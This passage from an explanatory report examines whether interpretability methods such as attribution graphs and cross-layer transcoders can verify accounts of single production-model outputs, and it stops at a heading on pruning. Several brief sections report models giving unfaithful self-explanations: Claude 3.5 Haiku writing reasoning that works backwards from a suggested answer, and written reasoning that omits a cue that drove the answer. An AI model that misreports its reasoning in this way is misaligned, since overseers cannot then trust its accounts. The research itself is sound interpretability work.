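# Can interpretability methods give verified accounts of individual production model outputs?

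## What it means to explain one output, and what counts as verified

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer, and tries to describe that computation in terms a person can follow. Much of this work concerns general abilities, such as how a model adds numbers or recalls facts. A narrower task is to explain one output of a production model, meaning a model that a developer has released for use rather than a small research model. An account of that output states the internal steps the model took to get there from the prompt. The account is verified once researchers have tested its predictions on the original model and found that they hold.

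The text of an answer doesn't show how the model produced it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical outputs may use very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A doctor who gets a sensible suggestion from a model would want to know which kind produced it.

### How a transformer produces one token

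Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters). A single run through the network, or forward pass, uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The pass begins with a lookup: each token in the prompt gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every token position then carries a running vector through all the layers of the network. This is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back in. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).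 If h is the residual stream on entry, and if one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers added, so it makes sense to ask how much each part of the network contributed to an output.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then mixes transformed copies of the vectors in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at the current position. A method can therefore explain what a head copies without explaining why it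 reads from those positions.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each (the simplest version sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries in the long list are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into the scores for the next token.

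### Why single neurons were long thought unreadable

One way to explain a forward pass is to list the active neurons and say what each one represents. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond cleanly to curves. It is harder in language models, because most neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra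 ones as partly overlapping directions. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise, so the network still does better by storing the extra features. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in small networks trained on synthetic data, but the researchers considered it very unclear how far the details carry over to large models.

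In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the mismatch between neurons and concepts a major impediment to the whole programme. The usual response has been to train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. The need for this second network is now in some dispute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites recent evidence that explanations built from plain MLP neurons can be just as sparse as those built from features.

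### Three questions about an output

People who ask why a model gave an answer may want quite different things, and a medical example helps to separate them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances".

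Input attribution methods score each part of the prompt by how much the output depended on it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two ways to check these scores. Researchers can delete the top-ranked parts and measure how far the probability of the original response falls, or they can test whether the scores predict the relative effects of different deletions. These methods need little enough computation to be used widely, though Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Even a perfectly accurate score for one part of the prompt, such as a blood pressure reading, would not show what the network did with it.

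Which internal steps led to the answer is a question for circuit methods. A circuit is a part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and their influence on each other as edges. The version that matters most for single outputs is the attribution graph, which covers one prompt and one output token. In the medical case the graph ran from features for pregnancy and high blood pressure to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and on to features for its other symptoms. The word "preeclampsia" appears nowhere in the prompt. (The same paper's simplest example, in which the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, has a similar shape.)

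One can also ask what content a single activation carried. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect one chosen property, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can describe much more of the content. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, a second copy turns the paragraph back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation resembles the original. The paragraphs usually get the theme right but can contain false details about the prompt.

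An activation may encode preeclampsia without the output depending on it, so decoding the concept doesn't show that it caused the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common mismatch between claim and evidence, in which researchers show only an association by decoding some information, but write as though they had shown what would happen if they changed it.

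### Four standards of verification

The field has no agreed test that an explanation must pass. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as criteria, and finds that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three. For accounts of single outputs, a scale of four rising standards is enough to sort most of the evidence, and the later sections use it:

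1. Plausibility: the account makes sense to a reader.
2. Intervention: when researchers change the activations that the account names, the original model responds as the account predicts.
3. Prediction: the account correctly predicts what the model does on new or edited prompts.
4. Proof: someone has proved a bound on the account's error.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the model's decision process, and a plausible one, which sounds reasonable to people. A graph full of well-labelled features is at first only plausible, because the labels come from people looking for sense in it.

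Testing starts with intervention. In the medical case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disease, the rival diagnosis already active in the graph. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features mattered, but weaker evidence that the account is right, since other accounts may pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which many incompatible circuits remained after selection for both faithfulness and small size. An intervention can also work for the wrong reason. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a known illusion in which changing one part of the activations moves the output through a previously dormant parallel pathway.

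A reported effect may also depend on which inputs and interventions the researchers happened to sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this by defining the measured quantity as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions, then putting a confidence interval around it. On a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model, the method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between techniques had no statistical support. For an account of one output, the set of inputs is a single prompt, so the result depends even more on the choice of interventions.

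Prediction is a stricter test, since the account must also apply to cases that nobody used to build it. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation it could not easily do, involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested a final answer. The attribution graph indicated that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to write its steps. If so, changing the suggestion should change the steps. When they tried this, the steps did change, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the prompt proposed. On an easier problem, where the graph showed a real calculation, the final answer stayed correct when they changed the suggestion.

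Successful prediction does not make up for missing interventions, however. A summary of how a model usually behaves can predict its behaviour well without describing its internal steps, which is why *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that high predictive accuracy does not by itself establish a mechanism. Prediction is a higher standard than intervention only for accounts that have met both.

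So far, proofs exist in much simpler settings than production models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied one-layer, attention-only transformers on the toy task of finding the largest of several numbers. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers using this method convert an explanation into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter computation. The main obstacle was that small, unstructured errors accumulate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to verifying an explanation of a single output, with circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a region of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models.

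### One output, general claims and the model's own reasons

An explanation of one output is narrower than a claim about how a model works. Barez and colleagues distinguish query-level circuits, which explain the decision on one input, from capability circuits, which should reproduce a skill across a set of examples. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Lindsey and colleagues traced a rhyming couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the rhyme word "rabbit" active before it began the second line. They found planned words of this kind in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed some plans. "The model plans its rhymes" would therefore be a poor explanation of the next poem. Generalizing from single outputs to a skill can also be difficult. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a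 trade-off, in models of up to four billion parameters, between circuits that stay stable across the examples of a task and circuits that are distinct to that task.

The "one output" being explained is also often a single token rather than a full response. A paragraph of text takes a hundred or more forward passes, each with its own computation. *Query Circuits* (2025) covers only single-token answers and says that all existing circuit discovery methods have the same limit. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a challenge.

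A model's own explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer, because the explanation comes from later forward passes that may not draw on the same computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

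The same gap matters in more serious cases. *What Would Falsify It?* builds on a finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can leave out a biasing cue that demonstrably drove its answer. In 2026, Anthropic conceded that its first explanation of a set of security incidents had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, tested 18 leading models and found that their self-reports help predict their behaviour. These self-reports helped more than explanations written by other models that had behaved the same way on the question, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests some access to information that outsiders lack. On the four-part scale, a self-report can do fairly well at prediction even though nobody has tested it by intervention, and it usually names no internal step to intervene on. It is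 best treated as a source of hypotheses for an account.

### Why production models are a special case

Circuit methods and interventions require the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the ability to read and change activations during a pass. For most production models, only the developer has this access. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing attribution graphs, but the library runs on models whose weights anyone can download. The examples are Gemma-2-2b, with about two billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1b, with about one billion. Outsiders can test an account of a closed model's output by sending edited prompts and checking whether the account predicts the responses, but only the developer can test it by intervention, and the developer usually wrote the account too.

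Size is the other difficulty. To trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues first trained replacement components with up to 30 million features. This took considerable resources up front, though later graphs can reuse the components. The training requirement also limits academic groups working on far smaller models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its feature-based experiments on only one model, because including the other four would have required training 108 more feature sets.

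When researchers have the model's weights and the tools, whether they can produce a verified account of a particular output depends on three practical measures: coverage (how much of the model's computation the account includes), the researcher time it takes, and the length of prompt it can handle. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported early results on all three. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the total computation. People needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of models in use at the time already ran to thousands of words.

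## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

Those results come from circuit tracing, a method Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. Researchers first train a second network, once per model, to approximate the model's MLP layers using features. For each new prompt, they correct this network so that it matches the model on that prompt, then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. Finally, they discard whatever had little effect on the output and group the rest into a graph that a person can read.

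To introduce the method, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model added "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might instead have memorised the ending from similar sentences in training. Both routes produce the same word, and the graph is meant to distinguish them.

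### Replacing the MLP layers with features

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool for finding features, reconstruct the activations at one point in the model from features. This can show which concepts are present at that point, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because the MLP's nonlinear function lies between them. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the nonlinear function.

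In the simpler version, the per-layer transcoder, each MLP layer has its own transcoder. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer ℓ, and y_ℓ the output of that MLP. The transcoder has an encoder matrix E_ℓ and a decoder matrix D_ℓ. Leaving out constant terms, it computes:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_ℓ a_ℓ

The vector a_ℓ has one entry for each feature, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of y_ℓ. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so most features are off at any given token. Each feature's encoder row is the direction in the residual stream that the feature responds to, and its decoder column is the vector it adds to the output when active.

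Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Its features read from one layer in the same way, but they can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The estimate for layer ℓ is then a sum over all the layers so far, where D_kℓ is the decoder from features in layer k to the output of layer ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1ℓ a_1 + D_2ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓℓ a_ℓ

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs, added up over layers:

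Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The second is a sparsity penalty, added up over every feature i in every layer:

λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_ℓi‖ · a_ℓi)

Here a_ℓi is the feature's activation, ‖D_ℓi‖ is the combined length of all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the decoder length in the formula, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, which would leave the output unchanged.

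The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 of its features were active at each token.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths in a graph. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to use it. A per-layer transcoder represents each amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. In graphs from an 18-layer research model, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoder.

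A shorter graph may also omit steps that the model takes. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the same output by different steps, so it has lower mechanistic faithfulness (the degree to which its steps match the original model's).

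Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters than per-layer ones, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers at five organisations, compared the two designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even when both had the same number of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Groups without the resources to train cross-layer transcoders can therefore still build useful graphs with per-layer ones. They can also use the model's own neurons as nodes, which requires no transcoder training.

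### Making the copy match on one prompt

The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of the MLP outputs. Each estimate is slightly wrong, and the errors build up as later layers compute from the results of earlier ones. The replacement model may therefore predict a different token from the original, in which case it would be of little use for explaining why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin".

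Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by building a local replacement model, which is valid only for the prompt under study. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, at every layer and token position
- the attention patterns
- the denominators in the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream according to its size

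They then run the replacement model with the recorded gaps added back as constants, and with the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values. The constants become the graph's error nodes. With these corrections, every activation and output score is identical to the original model's.

The construction guarantees this exact match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Even a transcoder with no useful features would match, since its error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The local replacement model and the original model may respond differently to any change in an activation.

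Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the graph can explain. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts "Austin" at the final token, "is", but the information about Dallas enters several layers earlier at a different position, so attention heads have to carry it to the final token. The graph shows what the heads carried and how it affected later features, but not why they read from "Dallas" rather than from another word.

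### Calculating the edges

The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each position, each error term and each of the likeliest output tokens. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

A_st = a_s · w_st

w_st = Σ_ℓ d_sℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum covers the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads. The vector d_sℓ is what s writes at layer ℓ (its decoder vector), and e_t is the direction that t responds to (its encoder vector). The matrix between them, the frozen Jacobian J_ℓ, describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and position would affect the residual stream at the target's layer and position with the model's nonlinear parts fixed. The weight is large if what s writes still points in t's direction when it reaches t.

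The Jacobian adds up every route between the two places. The residual stream carries a vector forward unchanged at its own token position. An attention head moves the vector to another position, multiplying it by the attention weight and by the head's own matrix. A feature active at "Dallas" can only affect the final "is" through attention heads. If a head at "is" gave "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.4, that route would carry 0.4 times the vector, transformed by the head's matrix. J_ℓ excludes routes through MLP layers because the features replace those layers. When "Dallas" affects "say Austin" through "Texas", the graph therefore has one edge into "Texas" and another out of it.

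All of this makes the effects additive. Before the threshold is applied, the input h_t to a target feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = A_1t + A_2t + A_3t + …

The method fixes the attention patterns and denominators because otherwise the effect of a Dallas feature on a Texas feature would depend on what all the other features were doing, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit. With them fixed, a researcher can take any feature in the graph and see what activated it and by how much. Edges from prompt tokens and error nodes follow similar formulas. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a path back beyond one.

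The software computes all the edges into one target with a single backward pass (a run through the network in reverse, which calculates how each earlier quantity affects a chosen later one). It repeats this for each target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has over two thousand feature nodes and potentially a few million edges between them.

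### Pruning the graph

Most of these edges have very little effect on the answer. But a feature with no direct edge to the output may still affect it strongly through other features, so pruning has to account for indirect effects.

Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide each node's incoming edges by their total so that they sum to one. The entries of the resulting matrix A are the shares of each node's input that come from each other node. Because of the absolute values, an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as an equally strong edge that activates it, so the scores measure how much a node mattered but not in which direction.

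A small version of the Dallas graph illustrates the next step. The shares below are invented to show the arithmetic, not measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Node | Sources of its input |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | "Dallas" 1.0 |
| "say a capital" | "capital" 1.0 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 0.5, "say a capital" 0.3, "Dallas" 0.2 |
| output "Austin" | "say Austin" 0.6, "Texas" 0.2, "say a capital" 0.2 |

"Dallas" has no direct edge to the output, so its entry in A for the output is zero. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths. Two of these connect "Dallas" to the output, one through "Texas" (1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20) and one through "say Austin" (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Multiplying by A again gives the three-step path through "Texas" and then "say Austin" (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30). Adding the three paths gives "Dallas" a total influence of 0.62 on the output, of which 0.50 runs through "Texas"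 and 0.12 bypasses it. The same calculation gives "capital" an influence of 0.38.

For the full graph, the indirect influence matrix B adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep. The expression on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, a node's influence is averaged over them, weighted by each token's probability.

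The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then recalculates A and B for the smaller graph and prunes the edges. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output. The algorithm keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

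Ameisen and colleagues picked both thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary. The choice greatly affects what a reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 236 nodes at a node threshold of 95%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. The smaller graphs are easier to follow but explain less of the computation, as their lower completeness scores show.

### From features to Dallas, Texas and Austin

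A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and at this stage its features have numbers but no labels. To label a feature, researchers look at passages of text that activate it strongly and at the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features near the start and end of the model tend to be easy to label, because many of the early ones respond to a particular word and many of the late ones promote one, as the group labelled "Say Austin" does. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers may also need to look at which other features they connect to.

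Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they at first took one feature to represent sums that end in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because addition has few enough inputs to check them all. Checking every input isn't possible for a feature that seems to be about Texas.

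The next step is to merge related features into supernodes, because transcoders often split what a person would regard as one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only "say during" features that were each active on some. A graph that treated every feature as a separate idea would therefore be crowded and misleading.

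Which features belong together depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that mattered for the answer was that the word begins with D, so the researchers grouped them by hand into one supernode. The edge between two supernodes is the average share of input that features in the target group get from the source group. Features that get most of their input from outside their own group count for more in this average.

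For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues produced a diagram of a few supernodes. The main path starts at "Dallas", whose features activate a group of features about Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin", which raises the score of the output token. A shortcut edge also goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

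From the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model both reasons in two steps and recalls a memorised link. But the graph shows this only for the replacement model. Intervention experiments are needed to test whether the original model does the same, and the researchers fixed their labels and groups before running any.

The researchers also made some choices about what the graph would show before grouping its nodes. For the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they tagged certain nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them, and they merged the error nodes of all layers into one per token position. Both steps make the graphs easier to explore, but they also mean that a published graph reflects the researchers' view of what was important as well as the influence scores.

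The graph of a given prompt has no natural size. Other groups have since drawn the Dallas graph for open models, and their versions vary widely. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 1,182 features for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and sorts 458 of them into eight supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, kept only 42 features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using per-layer transcoders and a much stricter threshold.

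However, the Texas step appears consistently. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) found it in the same Gemma model with a cross-layer transcoder. Its Texas supernode has six features, which read from layers between 4 and 20 and are all active at the word "Dallas". Changing the city to Oakland produced a California supernode instead. *ADAG* (2026) traced the question through the neurons of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and also obtained a "Dallas Texas" group.

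Patel and colleagues tested the pattern on 100 questions of this type, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They had a language model label and group the features, and it produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the language model had not grouped them. In the third, the graph contained no such features. This is good evidence that the two-step pattern is common for questions about capitals, but these questions are unusually simple because each has exactly one intermediate fact, which usually has a name.

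The joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", records of one run of a program rather than the program itself. The Dallas graph, for example, doesn't directly show how the model stores facts about cities and states. Working that out would require comparing graphs for many related prompts.

### Tools outside Anthropic

Outsiders can apply the same method to open models, mainly with circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic announced in 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two of the researchers who developed the original method. The library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions on features the user selects.

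Small models need only modest hardware. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Google's free Colab notebooks can provide, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, users can type a prompt and get a graph for Gemma 2 or a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model without any programming. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time the joint review came out. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other libraries, and in 2026 it added a version that traces attention as well.

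The largest model a user can trace depends mostly on which models someone has trained transcoders for. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues reported support for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters in version 0.5.0, a later release from a separate copy of the original code. The table combines that list with Google's release for Gemma 3.

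| Model family | Largest model with per-layer transcoders | Largest model with cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 27 billion parameters | 1 billion |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | none listed | 20 billion |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 14 billion | none listed |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | 1 billion |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the project that produced the Gemma 3 transcoders as covering every layer of five models. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the coverage of the 27-billion-parameter model as a way to study behaviour that only appears at scale. However, the transcoders at that size are all per-layer. The Hugging Face download page, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, lists cross-layer versions only for the two smallest models (270 million and one billion parameters).

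The computation required is probably the main reason. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI training. They estimate about 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version, using a transcoder with five million features and three times as much training data. Storage is also a problem because training needs every layer's activations for hundreds of millions of tokens.

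*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library that reduces both burdens. The library divides the features among several processors, skips the decoder calculations for inactive features and compresses the stored activations. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compression cut storage from roughly 20 terabytes to around 4. Training a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features then took 17 hours on eight H100s. The library passes the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer, which computes the graphs.

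Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, training per-layer transcoders for a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The model turns each image into 256 tokens, which the graph represents much like words. Labelling features is harder because a feature active on an image token has no accompanying text. The researchers added maps of the image regions the model attends to, but still relied on human experts to assemble the final circuits.

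Software that supports a model can draw an attribution graph for it, but that doesn't mean anyone has explained one of the model's outputs. Hanna and colleagues support models of up to 14 billion parameters, but both case studies in their paper use the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, as do all the experiments by Patel and colleagues.

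## How much of the computation the graph covers

An attribution graph accounts for the whole output score because its error nodes supply whatever the features don't reproduce. Graphs differ in how much of that total passes through readable nodes (prompt tokens and features) rather than error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores that run from 0 to 1. Both start from the shares used in pruning, where each node's inputs add up to one.

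### Two scores, worked on a toy graph

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt without passing through an error node. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give a compact formula for it. Any path traced backwards from the output must end at a prompt token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges. The influences of all these end points therefore add up to one, and the score is the part that belongs to the prompt tokens:

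replacement = Σ_p B_p

Here B_p is the total influence of prompt token p on the output, taken from the indirect influence matrix B.

The completeness score treats each step separately. For every node v that has inputs, let f_v be the share of its input that comes directly from readable nodes. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of one:

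completeness = Σ_v B_v f_v / Σ_v B_v

Suppose the output token gets 0.7 of its input from a single feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. Only one path avoids both error nodes. Its strength is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The remaining 0.44 consists of 0.30 from the output's own error node and 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7) from the feature's. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.7:

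completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.26 / 1.7 ≈ 0.74

The two scores differ because the replacement score multiplies shares along a path, while completeness averages them. If a second feature with the same split of 0.8 and 0.2 sat between the first feature and the prompt, the replacement score would fall to 0.45 and completeness would rise slightly to 0.76. When a graph has high completeness and a low replacement score, a reader can explain most individual steps, but much of what reached the output cannot be traced back to the prompt.

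### Measured values

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with graphs of their 18-layer research model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". A cross-layer transcoder with ten million features gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored lower, at 0.78 and 0.37.

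The two designs have nearly the same completeness scores, so the cross-layer transcoder's much higher replacement score probably comes mainly from its shorter paths. If readable nodes supplied 80% of the input at every step, a path of 2.3 steps, the average for the cross-layer design, would keep about 0.60 of its influence free of errors (0.8^2.3). The same calculation for the per-layer design, with 78% and 3.7 steps, gives 0.40. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores.

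A stricter test runs the replacement model without the error nodes. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

The reconstruction error was about 11.5% relative to the size of the MLP outputs for the research model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For the production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7%, with 235 active. Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the error despite having three times as many features in total.

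Higher reconstruction error does not always mean lower graph scores, so error alone can't show that graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku score lower. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their best one left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, yet its graphs averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. Another version, which used JumpReLU, had the worst reconstruction of the four they compared (32% unexplained) but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute that score to its 452 active features per token, against 360 or fewer for the others, which gave influence more ways to reach the output through features.

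An error node affects the scores only to the extent that later nodes respond to it, so a large error barely lowers them if it points in a direction that no influential feature responds to. The scores are useful for comparing two transcoders on the same model and prompts, but a graph that scores 0.90 on one model may not explain more than a graph that scores 0.80 on another.

An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last of the 36 layers. Features in middle layers tend to be the most abstract, so the error is probably largest in the layers that contain an account's intermediate steps.

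In the same experiments, doubling the number of features cut the unexplained share by only about 11%. At that rate, halving the share would take roughly 75 times as many features. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the fourfold range tested, but Ameisen and colleagues also found diminishing returns from larger transcoders.

### What pruning removes

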